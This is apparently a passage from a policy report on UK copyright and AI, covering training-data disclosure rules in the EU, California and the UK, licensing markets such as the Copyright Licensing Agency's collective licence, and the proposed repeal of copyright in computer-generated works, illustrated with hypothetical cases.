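Many right holders want Parliament to require any model offered in the UK to comply with UK copyright law, as option 1 and Baroness Kidron's first amendments proposed. Such a rule would go further than a win for Getty, because Parliament could include services that run on foreign servers and drop the need to prove what an importer knew.

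Supporters can point out that importers of other goods must meet British standards. The law firm Briffa said in *Practical issues flowing from Getty Images v Stability AI* that the High Court ruling showed how hard it is to enforce UK copyright against models trained elsewhere. Nick Eziefula, a lawyer at Simkins, said in CMU's *Judgement in Getty's UK lawsuit against Stability underscores growing gap* that creators were now looking to lawmakers for clearer answers.

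Developers object that this would penalise training that was legal where it took place. A company that follows American law would also have to meet British rules, and potentially those of every other country where it has users. The objection is strongest against a rule that requires a licence for every work, since a developer cannot easily remove British photographs from a model it has already trained. The developer might then keep the model out of the UK, and the government rejected the idea in March 2026 mainly because of this risk. The comparison with imported goods is also imperfect, because safety standards usually apply to the product, while this rule would apply to how the developer trained the model.

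The UK government said in March that it would monitor "judicial outcomes" on AI systems developed abroad. It also said that any new enforcement measures must leave the UK able to access the latest technology. Waiting for the Court of Appeal makes some sense, because ministers could otherwise base legislation on a reading of the 1988 Act that the court then rejects. But the court will decide only what a definition in that Act means. Smith said she could rule only on what remained of Getty's case, not on the wider balance between the creative and AI industries. Whichever side wins, ministers would still have to decide what to do about hosted services.

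Getty said in a statement after the High Court ruling that it would use the judge's findings of fact in its American case against Stability, according to Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry*. It also urged governments, including the UK's, to bring in stronger transparency rules.

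## Whether AI developers should have to disclose what they trained on

UK law does not require AI developers to publish what they trained a model on or how they obtained the material. Getty could bring its case partly because Stability AI admitted using some of its pictures, but most right holders have no such admission. An author may need a developer's records to have enough evidence to sue, but may have to sue before she can demand them. The UK government accepted in March 2026 that getting this information through litigation can be very expensive, particularly for individuals and small firms.

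Right holders asked for transparency more than for any other measure in the consultation. Transparency would help them price a licence, since a publisher that doesn't know how many of its books a developer used is in a poor position to negotiate. The Publishers Association cited a report that AI developers spend only 0.1% of their budgets on licensing, and expected them to spend far more if copyright became easier to enforce. Creative groups generally wanted disclosure rules whether or not ministers created a new exception.

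Over 90% of those who answered the relevant consultation question agreed that developers should disclose the sources of their training material. But respondents disagreed over how much detail developers should give and whether the law should require it. Technology firms generally preferred voluntary, high-level disclosure, while most creative groups wanted detailed disclosure by law.

### What a novelist could learn

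Suppose a British novelist published a thriller in 2015. Her publisher has put the first chapter on its website, she posts short stories on her own small site, and someone has uploaded the whole thriller to a pirate library. An American developer trains a chatbot on all of it.

| What the developer discloses | What the novelist could learn | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A list of datasets | Which collections the developer used. She could search them for her work if they are public and the developer gives the version | Name the collections, which it should already know |
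| A list of websites crawled | That the developer took material from her publisher's site or the pirate library, but not which pages it used. A list of only the largest sources might omit her own site | Sort its crawling records by website |
| A record of individual works | That the developer used her thriller, and which copy | Track each file from collection to training, and identify the work in it |

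If the developer listed the pirate library, the novelist would have good reason to suspect copying. But developers discard some of what they collect, so the novelist would need the record of works to be sure.

Such a record is easier to produce for books, which usually have a title page and an ISBN, than for photographs on a blog. Many creative groups would accept information that lets owners identify their own works. The News Media Association, for example, asked for file names, metadata, the publisher's name and digital object identifiers, the permanent codes that many publishers give to articles. Developers would then have to record where each file came from, but not who owns it.

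### Public summaries and answers on request

Some respondents proposed two tiers of disclosure. Developers would publish a summary of their sources at dataset level, and a right holder checking for a specific breach could ask for details of individual works. The second tier would resemble a subject access request, which lets people ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them. A novelist, for example, would send in her book's title, and the developer would search its records and reply.

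Answering requests about individual works would reveal less to competitors than publishing a list of works, but developers would still have to keep detailed records. The developer of a popular chatbot might also receive so many requests that it would need an automatic search tool. A novelist who was told "no" would have to trust that answer unless someone independent could inspect the records.

The government's technical working group on transparency discussed similar ideas in late 2025. Its members generally agreed that disclosure should be useful enough to act on, but disagreed about how much detail that requires. Some wanted developers to keep detailed records for right holders to consult, while others thought this was too burdensome for small firms.

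### Developers' objections

Developers large and small told the UK government that listing every work would be difficult and expensive. A single web page may contain an article, a photograph and a quoted poem, each with a different owner and often without reliable metadata. The Startup Coalition said that software would make mistakes and that start-ups could not afford to have staff correct them. Respondents from the creative industries replied that developers would "merely be keeping a record of what they are doing already".

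That reply is convincing for lists of datasets and websites, but less so for lists of individual works. Much of the difficulty comes from naming owners, though, which developers could avoid by disclosing web addresses and file names instead. Most of the remaining burden would be record-keeping, which should be manageable for new models but could be hard for models whose developers kept poor records.

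The second objection is that disclosure could expose trade secrets. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, has argued in an American court that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. This is plausible, but right holders don't need the most sensitive details, such as how a developer filters its data or how much of each source it uses. A novelist only needs to know whether her book is in the training data and how the developer got it.

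Developers may also object to disclosure because they fear lawsuits. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out that compulsory summaries may create legal exposure for them. This objection is weak where the copying was unlawful, because one purpose of disclosure is to help right holders enforce their rights. It is stronger where the copying was lawful but a developer still has to pay to defend it.

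Lawmakers can require less disclosure from small firms, as the EU does. A legal duty may also be fairer than a voluntary code, because a developer that discloses its sources when its competitors do not takes on the legal and commercial risks alone.

### The EU's training-data summaries

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model there to publish a summary of its training content, even if they trained it elsewhere. The form is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Developers must:

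- name the large public datasets they used;
- describe the material they crawled, with the crawlers' names and the dates;
- list the top 10% of the web domains they crawled, by amount of content (for small firms, the top 5% or 1,000 domains);
- disclose any use of data from their own users or from other AI models;
- explain how they respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The form combines the first two levels of disclosure in the table. It does not cover individual works, or the documents that a chatbot looks up when answering a question. Developers need to give little detail about data they licensed commercially from right holders. They must name other private datasets from third parties only if those datasets are publicly known, and can describe the rest in general terms. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed a stricter form, complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*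 that the Commission had "watered down" much of the detail.

The Commission also recommends that developers voluntarily tell right holders, on request, whether they used protected content from a website that is not on the published list. The recommendation covers works that right holders have put online themselves, so the novelist could ask about her own site, but apparently not about the pirate library.

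The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until a year later. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Few developers complied in the year without enforcement. By March 2026, researchers in Dublin had found summaries from only four providers, all for small or open-source models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. They argued that if small teams could produce a good summary, well-funded laboratories could too. This is a fair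 answer to complaints about the cost of the EU's form, but it barely addresses the cost of recording individual works.

The number of public summaries rose to 39 by 7 August, five days after enforcement began, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. Some of the increase came from new models, but the threat of fines probably explains much of it.

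### Whether the summaries are usable

The lab graded 64 of the 80 summaries for usefulness. Eleven received a B+ or better, mostly from smaller developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received a D+. The researchers set their own criteria and want fuller disclosure, so the grades are partly a matter of opinion.

In August, the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody could check which pages they had used. Some summaries were so hard to find that the researchers only came across them by accident.

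The novelist would learn very little from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*. In its entry on private datasets from third parties, OpenAI wrote that the data covers "a diverse set of domains and contexts". She has no way to tell whether her thriller is in one of those datasets. Nobody seems to have surveyed right holders about whether they have used the summaries, but this example suggests that few could base a claim or a licence negotiation on them.

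The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Officials asked more than 30 companies, including some that had published no summary, how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. No fine appears to have followed by early December. The office can require corrections to a summary, but it will not check whether a developer used a particular work, which right holders still have to prove in court.

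### California's lighter law

California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" covering 12 topics, including the sources or owners of their datasets, whether the datasets contain copyright material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected the data. Developers do not have to list websites or individual works. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law does not define "high-level".

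OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published training data disclosures by California's deadline, according to Mondaq's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect*. They moved much faster than they had in Europe, even though the California law sets no penalty of its own. The law's limited requirements probably helped. The early disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic were broad and avoided details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). The law firm Goodwin expected other developers to model theirs on these two (*California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*, 2026).

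Popular AI concluded that an illustrator might learn the source of a dataset and when the developer collected it. She could use that as a lead, but not as proof.

xAI sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it, arguing that the law violates its right to free speech and would make it reveal trade secrets. The state replied that xAI had not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November but had not ruled ten days later.

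### Best practice first in the UK

The UK government plans to develop best practice on disclosure before deciding whether to legislate, as part of the review of creators' control it announced in March. It wants developers based abroad to take part.

Ministers gave few further details in their August reply to Phelan's petition for a statutory disclosure duty. The government said it was considering what information creators would find useful and developers could reasonably provide, and how disclosure could support licensing and enforcement. It was speaking to both industries, lawyers, technical experts, standards bodies and Parliament. A statutory duty was still possible, but the government said any requirement would have to be useful, workable and proportionate.

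The government does not appear to have published any findings from the review by early December, or a date for them.

The EU's experience is a reason not to rely on best practice alone. Several of the largest developers published no summary of their training data when the law required one but they faced no fines. They have even less reason to follow a voluntary British code, at least if following it would mean publishing more than they already do elsewhere. The government could still use the code to test what right holders need before writing a law.

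Copying the EU's form into UK law would achieve little, because British right holders can already read the EU summaries online. A UK duty would be more useful if it required developers to answer questions about individual works, or covered the documents that chatbots look up. But developers resist these requirements most, and ministers worry that strict rules would keep some models out of the UK.

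### Who would enforce a duty

The UK government has not said who would enforce a disclosure duty, and has promised only to consider regulatory oversight if it legislates. Baroness Kidron's first amendments would have given the job to the Information Commissioner, who already handles complaints about subject access requests. Creative groups suggested fines, regular audits and limits on releasing models trained on unauthorised material. Any regulator would need the power to inspect training records, because right holders cannot verify a developer's answers themselves.

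For now, individuals have to enforce their own rights. The Intellectual Property Enforcement Court in London hears copyright disputes worth up to £10,000 on its small claims track. Claimants can manage without a lawyer and do not usually have to pay the other side's legal costs if they lose. But each side normally has to produce only the documents it intends to rely on, so a developer could withhold its training records.

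The small claims track is therefore most useful to someone who already has evidence, such as a photographer who finds her picture on a company's website. The novelist could look for her thriller in public datasets or test whether the chatbot repeats passages from it. If she found it in a dataset, she would still have to show that the developer used that dataset and copied the book in the UK.

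## Whether licensing can work without new legislation

Right holders who cannot afford to sue an AI developer may still be able to sell it a licence, and ministers are relying on the market to make that possible. In March 2026 the UK government proposed "not to intervene in the licensing market at this stage" because it had too little evidence to justify intervention. It expected licensing to keep growing, helped somewhat by best practice on disclosure and technical standards, and promised to keep monitoring how individuals and small firms were doing.

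The creative and technology industries had both asked, at least in part, for licensing without government intervention. UK Music called such intervention unnecessary, and techUK supported "an industry-led approach". But most creative organisations also wanted a disclosure duty. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots* that in October 2026 newspaper executives and editors were still asking the Prime Minister to back a transparency bill.

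### What developers pay for

An AI licence usually specifies which works it covers, what the developer may do with them, where, for how long and at what price. A developer that licenses novels for training or fine-tuning may need to copy them only once, and the finished model keeps what it learned. The contract therefore has to specify whether the developer can keep using that model after the licence expires, and whether it can train the next one on the same books. A chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) needs new articles every day, and the developer loses access to them when the deal ends, so a news publisher has more bargaining power at renewal than a novelist does.

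Payment terms vary just as much. HarperCollins reportedly asked authors to license their books for $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Reach, which owns the Mirror and the Express, agreed in 2026 that Amazon would pay based on how much it used Reach's content in its Nova model and Alexa assistant. Ed Newton-Rex, who used to work at Stability AI, told peers that the company had licensed 800,000 songs for a share of its revenue.

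Some of these agreements are really deals for access to files, not copyright licences. Reema Selhi of DACS, the visual artists' copyright body, made this point in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), describing Getty's agreement with Perplexity, an AI search company, as a deal for access to high-quality images and their metadata. A developer can pay for well-organised files without accepting that it needs permission to copy the pictures.

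Right holders can sell in four main ways:

- Direct deals: a publisher, record label or image library negotiates with one developer.
- Collective licences: one body licenses the works of many owners and shares out the fees.
- Marketplaces: private intermediaries such as Created by Humans and Defined.ai connect owners with developers.
- Pay-per-crawl: a website blocks AI crawlers unless the companies that run them pay for access. Cloudflare and TollBit offer tools for this.

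Like robots.txt, pay-per-crawl doesn't help creators whose pictures are on other people's websites. It also charges for collecting a page, whatever the developer does with it afterwards. The Internet Licensing Collective bases payment on use instead. Yahoo became its first customer in November 2026 (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). Deck (2026), summarising the same article, writes that payments take into account how much of a publisher's content an AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher.

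### The deals so far

UK-owned companies made about 14 major AI licensing deals in 2024, all in news or academic publishing. The buyers were four American AI companies, so the government counted the deals as a net inflow of money to the UK. Taylor & Francis, an academic publisher, made one worth at least $10 million. Smaller news deals reportedly bring in about £4 million a year, while OpenAI pays News Corp, the American owner of The Times and The Sun, an estimated £40 million a year.

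News publishers also dominate licensing internationally. CREATe found that they had made 68% of the deals announced between March 2023 and February 2025, compared with 14% for image companies and 7% for academic publishers. OpenAI and Perplexity signed deals more often than Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, perhaps because the larger companies can use data from their own platforms.

More buyers have appeared since then. News Corp agreed a deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year, according to Tobitt. Google announced its first AI deals with publishers in December 2025, but described them as extensions of existing partnerships and did not mention licensing. In music, the AI company Udio made agreements with Universal and Warner after legal disputes with both. Udio and ElevenLabs, which makes AI audio tools, also signed with Merlin, which licenses music for independent labels. Getty announced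 in June 2026 that OpenAI could display its pictures. In *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, Gould (2026) wrote that the deal raised questions about the fair treatment of artists.

These deals show that developers will pay for some content, but few reveal much about small British copyright owners. The best figure for that group comes from the Independent Publishers' Guild, where 39% of members had licensed content or were in active discussions. This is encouraging, but it counts publishers that are still in talks together with those that have been paid.

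### The Copyright Licensing Agency's licence

The main British attempt to bring smaller copyright owners into the market is a new collective licence from the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), a non-profit body that already sells licences for copying from books, journals and magazines. The licence covers text only and allows training, fine-tuning and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Publishers join through Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) and authors through the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS). Joining is voluntary, and members can still make direct deals.

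CLA announced plans to launch the licence in the third quarter of 2025, but later moved the launch to 2026. On 10 March 2026 PLS began asking publishers to opt in and supply their content. *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that CLA has built an online store where AI companies can pay to use this material. This is more useful to developers than permission alone, because they also receive the text and do not have to scrape it. CLA also advertises indemnity protection.

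More than 250 publishers have opted in, according to Books+Publishing's *More than 250 UK publishers opt in to collective AI licensing scheme*. That is a reasonable start, although PLS represents over 4,500. Self-published authors can take part if they belong to ALCS, as Holloway noted in *News Summary*. Visual artists' bodies had not joined when Selhi gave evidence in December 2025. These bodies cannot work out what a developer owes without knowing where it found an image, because the same picture may appear on a book cover, in a magazine and on a gallery's website.

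CLA had begun early talks with AI companies by March, but as of early December 2026 no developer appears to have announced buying the licence. CLA already sells a narrower permission that lets employees put published material into AI tools as prompts. This may be easier to sell, because an employer with staff in Britain cannot avoid UK law by training a model elsewhere.

### Dividing a collective fee

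A collective licence can raise a lot of money and still pay each author very little. In a hypothetical scheme, developers pay £10 million a year in total, the licensing bodies keep 10% for their costs, and authors and publishers share the remaining £9 million equally. A real scheme would probably pay more for works that developers use more.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total licence fees | £10 million |
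| Left after costs | £9 million |
| Authors' half | £4.5 million |
| Each author's share, if 30,000 take part | £150 |
| Each author's share, if 130,000 take part | About £35 |

When more authors join, each receives less unless developers pay more for the larger collection. An author with one book would earn much more from HarperCollins's direct deal, which offered $2,500 as the author's half, but most authors have no such offer.

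Existing collective payments are a better comparison. In September 2026 ALCS prepared to pay 31,569 members an average of about £394 each, or £12.4 million in total, for other uses of their work, such as photocopying. To pay 30,000 authors that average under the assumptions above, developers would have to spend about £26 million a year. This is less than OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp alone, so it is possible if large developers buy the licence, but hard to imagine if only a few British start-ups do.

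Authors still seem to want a collective licensing scheme. In an ALCS survey of 13,574 members, reported by Publishers Weekly, about 81% said they would welcome one, though they did not commit to a price.

### The Creative Content Exchange

The government is itself piloting a marketplace for digitised cultural material, the Creative Content Exchange, with 12 institutions. Baroness Twycross, a minister, said in Parallel Parliament's *Arts* (2025) that the pilot would "test the need for a new marketplace". The Natural History Museum (2026), which hosts the project, described it as a "small, closed pilot".

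Ministers wanted a pilot platform running by summer 2026. The project team was still developing it on 23 July, according to *Creative Content Exchange*, a page from the public research funder UKRI. It appears not to have launched by early December. The UK Government's *R&D MAP Creative Content Exchange pilot* offers grants to help early sellers join by May 2027, and the marketplace is supposed to support itself by 2030.

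Newton-Rex told the Lords committee that the exchange was "a solution in search of a problem", since private marketplaces already exist. He also feared that ministers would use it to make a new copyright exception look fairer, though there is no sign of that so far. A museum with useful scans but no sales team may well need the exchange's help. But the pilot will provide little evidence of whether a freelance illustrator can sell a licence, because its first sellers are mostly public institutions with large collections.

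### Selling what developers can copy abroad for free

DACS has tried to sell AI developers pictures that they can probably find elsewhere. Its bank holds about 200,000 high-quality images, including a few that the Andy Warhol Foundation released only to DACS. Selhi told peers that no AI company had been interested in paying for the images.

Newton-Rex, who now runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that campaigns for creators, gave three reasons why developers buy licences: they have decided on principle to license everything, they want material that is not on the open web, or they are afraid of being sued. These reasons fit the known deals quite well, since academic publishers keep much of their work behind paywalls and record labels have a reputation for suing. A photographer who has no lawyer and whose work is on an open website gives developers little reason to pay for access or fear a lawsuit.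 Newton-Rex also said that investors had turned down companies because they paid for training data and their competitors did not.

Tom West, the chief executive of PLS, was more optimistic. He told Press Gazette that large developers would buy collective licences because websites are blocking more crawlers, lawsuits are making unlicensed copying riskier, and AI companies are realising that they need people to keep producing good material. There is decent evidence for the argument about blocking. The government's impact assessment includes an estimate that 79% of top news sites use some protection against AI scraping, and Reddit sold licences after it restricted access. The argument about supporting creators is weaker, because each developer would benefit if only its competitors paid for new writing.

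Publishers are also trying to make free copying less attractive. Some have added website terms that allow crawling only for search, and plan to bill AI companies that scrape for anything else, according to *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026). They still have to identify who is scraping their sites before they can send a bill. The BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, Sky News and the Telegraph formed a coalition called SPUR in February 2026 to agree licensing standards, though not prices. The New York Times has since joined, according to *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026).

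Free copying abroad probably harms the market for training licences much more than the market for current news. Many news deals let chatbots use a publisher's content when they answer questions, which gives them recent news that their training data lacks. As the CCIA argued, developers would probably still want such deals even if they could train for free.

British companies that adapt models in the UK are another promising group of customers. Serena Dederding, CLA's general counsel, told peers that businesses wanted good published material for small language models and were keen to comply with copyright law. If she is right, the CLA licence may sell to banks and law firms before it sells to OpenAI. However, she was describing interest from possible customers who had not yet seen a final price.

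### Payments to freelancers and prices for start-ups

The government admitted that it is often unclear whether large licensing deals pay freelancers at all. Whether freelancers can claim payment depends on their contracts. A photographer who kept her copyright can ask for a share, but one who sold it to a newspaper may have no claim when the newspaper licenses its archive. The Council of Music Makers, which represents musicians and songwriters, wants companies to get specific consent for AI uses rather than rely on "generic terms in old agreements".

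Right holders' groups can reply that collective licences pay authors directly under agreed rules, so authors do not depend on their publishers' goodwill. This is an advantage of the CLA scheme, but it does not extend to direct deals, which account for most of the known money. Many technology companies also expect any single work to be worth very little as training data.

Small developers have the opposite worry. The Startup Coalition and the Open Source Alliance told the government that licensing would favour large companies and put knowledge in "walled gardens". A start-up cannot compete with Meta for News Corp's archive. It also cannot spend months negotiating with hundreds of small publishers, even if each charges little.

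A collective licence removes most of the cost of negotiating, but a start-up still has to pay the fee. CLA says it will tailor the licence to each use but does not advertise a price. A share of future revenue, like the one Stability AI agreed for its songs, would suit a start-up better than a large payment in advance, because the start-up would owe little if its product failed. If CLA asked for too much, the start-up might be able to go to the Copyright Tribunal, an independent body that settles licensing disputes. On such terms, a start-up could probably afford the licences for a specialist model, but probably not for a general chatbot, because no licence on sale in the UK covers anything close to the whole web.

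### A statutory licence or a levy

Ministers already have one way to widen collective licensing without a new Act. Under extended collective licensing, they can authorise a body that represents many owners to license similar works by people who have not joined, unless those people opt out. No such scheme operates in the UK, and CLA would have to show that it represented enough of the affected owners. A scheme would expand the collection available to developers well beyond a few hundred publishers. An author who missed the chance to opt out would lose control of her work, as under option 3, the exception with an opt-out, but she would be owed a payment.

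A statutory licence would go further by letting every developer use copyrighted work for a payment set by law, as India has proposed. Developers would no longer have to find copyright owners, who would lose the right to refuse. UK Music defended voluntary licensing because it lets owners keep control and negotiate their own terms. The BPI, which represents record labels, said that labels earn only a fraction as much from even voluntary collective licences as from direct deals, so its members would probably lose money as well as control under a statutory licence.

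Many developers also dislike collective licensing. Anthropic accepted that compulsory or collective licensing could make transactions cheaper, but said it would raise "many questions and potential problems". Meta said that pressure to license collectively would make the UK "highly unattractive". A company that trains its models in the United States does not need a UK licence to do so, and therefore has little reason to pay for one.

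A levy, which Bournemouth University's Centre for IP Policy and Management suggested to the government, could avoid that problem. If Parliament charged AI companies a percentage of their UK revenue, they would owe it wherever they had trained their models, even if their chatbots ran on foreign servers. But the UK has never had a copyright levy, and the money would be hard to share out fairly without better records of what developers used. Companies that already buy licences would pay twice unless they could deduct their licence fees. Right holders would be paid, but those who object to AI training on principle could not refuse it.

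CREATe's proposed right to a share of licensing income is a form of "equitable remuneration". The Musicians' Union and the British Equity Collecting Society, which collects payments for performers, also favoured such a right. Performers already have one when someone broadcasts a recording of them. They cannot stop the broadcast, but the owner of the recording has to pay them. A similar right for AI licences would be the most direct way to address freelancers' pay, and it need not cost developers more. Publishers and labels would bear much of the cost, which may be one reason the larger creative companies have not made it a priority.

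The Alliance for IP, Creative UK and Animation UK suggested tax credits for developers that buy licences or show that they comply with copyright law. The credits could help start-ups, but taxpayers would pay part of the cost of licences that right holders say the law already requires.

### Signs that the market is working

Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) argues that governments need to act now, because the prices and intermediaries' fees that companies are agreeing today will be hard to change later. This gives ministers a good reason to decide, before they wait for more evidence, what would make them intervene, but they have not done so.

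The CLA licence is the clearest test of the government's approach. That approach will look much better if several developers buy the licence in 2027, including at least one large American company, and ALCS starts paying authors. If thousands of publishers join but no developers buy it, the problem will be a lack of demand, which another marketplace will not solve.

To judge whether licensing works, it would help to know whether developers are paying for work that anyone can read online, how much of the income reaches freelancers, and whether companies renew their early deals at similar prices. Renewals matter because a developer that bought a licence only to avoid a lawsuit may stop paying if it wins in court. The number of announced deals is a poor measure, since a few large copyright owners could account for most of the money.

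The culture department has begun to collect some of this. In spring 2026 it commissioned a survey of right holders' licensing income and their ability to license work for AI, according to *Have your say* (2026), a notice from the fashion and textile trade body UKFT. To learn whether small developers are being priced out, officials would also have to survey start-ups that asked for a licence but did not buy one.

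## The proposal to end copyright in works made by computer without a human author

In March 2026, the UK government proposed only one change to copyright law, and it concerns what AI systems produce rather than what developers train them on. Under the 1988 Act, a work made by a computer without a human author can have copyright in the UK. The government proposes to end this unless it finds evidence that the protection is worth keeping. Works that people create with AI's help would keep their copyright.

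### Who counts as the author when nobody is

A work's author is normally the person who creates it. For "computer-generated" literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 instead treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. Section 178 defines a computer-generated work as one that a computer produces where "there is no human author".

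Copyright in such a work lasts for 50 years from the end of the year in which the computer made it, so a picture generated in 2026 is protected until the end of 2076. Ordinary copyright lasts until 70 years after the author's death. *The UK's Curious Case of Copyright for AI-Generated Works* (Ong, 2025) explains that the person who made the arrangements also gets no moral rights, such as the right to be named as the author.

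Lord Young, then the Trade and Industry Secretary, told the Lords in November 1987 that this was "the first copyright legislation anywhere in the world" to deal specifically with AI. He wanted people to be able to invest in AI systems "with confidence". According to the UK government, the rule was also meant to cover statistical data, weather maps and the output of expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's judgement.

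The computing industry had lobbied for protection because it feared that the previous Act, from 1956, covered computer output only where a person directly controlled how it was conceived and made. *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* (2025), a journal article based on archival research, found that the lobbyists had asked for something like the rights in sound recordings and films, which do not depend on creativity. Parliament instead put computer-generated works in the same category as novels and paintings, which must be original, and that choice causes most of the legal trouble today.

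### One ruling in almost 40 years

Only one court has applied section 9(3). Nova, a British company, made an arcade pool game called Pocket Money and sued the makers of two rival games for copying it. Pocket Money's program built each picture on the screen by laying images of the balls and cue over an image of the table. Mr Justice Kitchin (2006), in *Nova Productions Ltd v Mazooma Games Ltd & Ors*, held that these composite frames were artistic works, created either by the game's designer, Mr Jones, or by his program. If the program had created them, Jones was still the author under section 9(3), because he had devised the game's appearance and rules and written the code. The player had no claim, although turning the knob changed what appeared on the screen, because "all he has done is to play the game."

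Kitchin did not have to decide whether the frames lacked a human author, because Jones was the author either way, so the case is weaker authority than it looks.

The Court of Appeal had another chance to interpret section 9(3) in 2023, in THJ Systems v Sheridan, a dispute over financial charts produced by software. City Law Forum's *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works (CGW) in THJ Systems v Sheridan* (2024) points out that the developer and a user of the software both claimed the charts under that section. The court did not have to interpret it, because it found that the developer had made enough creative choices, such as colours and fonts, to be the charts' human author. Ong sees a tendency here for judges to look for a human author first and treat section 9(3) as a fallback.

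### The problem with originality

In 1987 the legal standard for an "original" work was lower than it is now. Lord Beaverbrook, speaking for the government, told peers that a work was original if its author had created it independently, using enough skill, knowledge, creative labour, taste or judgement (Hansard, 1987). Another peer noted that even railway timetables had qualified. A judge applying that test might have found that setting up a computer involved enough skill.

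UK courts later adopted a test from EU law, under which a work must be the "author's own intellectual creation". Wolters Kluwer's *UK Court of Appeal rules on copyright in GUIs* describes this as more demanding than the old test of skill and labour. A work has to express its author's free and creative choices and show a "personal touch", but it does not need artistic merit.

A work with no human author seems unable to meet this test, yet section 9(3) applies only to works with no human author. Ong argues that the law presumes such works to be original. The UK government thinks a court would be unlikely to rule that the section can never apply, because Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect. Both answers are reasonable, but neither gives a judge a way to tell an original machine-made picture from an unoriginal one. Until a court decides, anyone relying on the section risks having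 no copyright under it.

### Three pictures of a lighthouse

Suppose a café owner types "a lighthouse in a storm, oil painting" into an image generator and prints the first result on her menus. An artist generates a similar picture, then spends two days repainting the sky, moving the lighthouse and adding figures she has drawn herself. A travel company runs software that reads the weather forecast each morning, writes its own prompts and publishes 5,000 pictures of coastal resorts that no employee looks at.

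| Picture | Position today | After repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Café owner's single prompt | Probably no human author; 50 years under section 9(3), if the section works | No copyright |
| Artist's edited version | Ordinary copyright for her life plus 70 years, with moral rights | The same, for what she contributed |
| Travel company's automated pictures | Probably no human author; 50 years under section 9(3), if the section works | No copyright, except where a person's design choices show in the pictures |

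Lawyers disagree about who made the arrangements for creating the café owner's picture. The UK government says it will usually be the person who typed the prompt. DLA Piper's *Public Domain Day 2026* says the Pocket Money case suggests it is the developer of the AI tool, depending on what the developer and user have agreed. The government's view seems better for image generators, because Jones had designed the table, the balls and the rules behind every frame, whereas the developer of an image generator does not decide what a particular picture will show. The question may rarely matter if developers do not want the rights, and OpenAI told the consultation that it does not claim copyright in its models' outputs.

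A longer prompt might make the café owner an author in the ordinary sense. A&O Shearman's *Ownership of AI generated content in the UK* explains that someone who suggests the outline of a plot has no copyright in the novel another person writes from it, but someone who contributes sufficiently detailed and original ideas may be an author. By analogy, a prompt that specifies the composition, light and colours might be enough. A Chinese court accepted a similar argument when it ruled for a man whose prompts had determined details of an image. It is uncertain how much detail an English court would require, and this would matter more after repeal, because an image without a human author would then have no copyright.

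After repeal, the artist would keep her copyright, but perhaps not in every part of the picture. If a rival copied only a patch of sea that she had left as the model produced it, she would probably struggle to show that he had taken her own expression. Section 9(3) might give her a claim to that patch today. Without it, she would have good reason to save her drafts to prove which parts were hers.

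The travel company is the closest of the three to Jones because its staff wrote the rules that produce each picture. It is therefore the most likely to count as the arranger under current law, and would lose the most from repeal. But if its designers had fixed the layout, lettering and colour scheme, a court might find human authorship in those features, as one did with the financial charts, though anyone could still copy the lighthouse itself.

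### Songs and videos would keep some protection

Repeal would affect AI-generated music and video much less than text and still images. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 requires only literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works to be original, not sound recordings or films, so a recording of birdsong has much the same protection as a recording of a symphony. The UK government says this protection also covers AI-generated recordings and films.

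The author of a sound recording is its producer, the person who makes the arrangements necessary for recording it. Copyright lasts for 50 years after the recording is made, or 70 years after publication if the producer publishes it within that time. A film's term normally depends on when its director, writers and composer die. If a film has none of these people, copyright lasts for 50 years after it is made.

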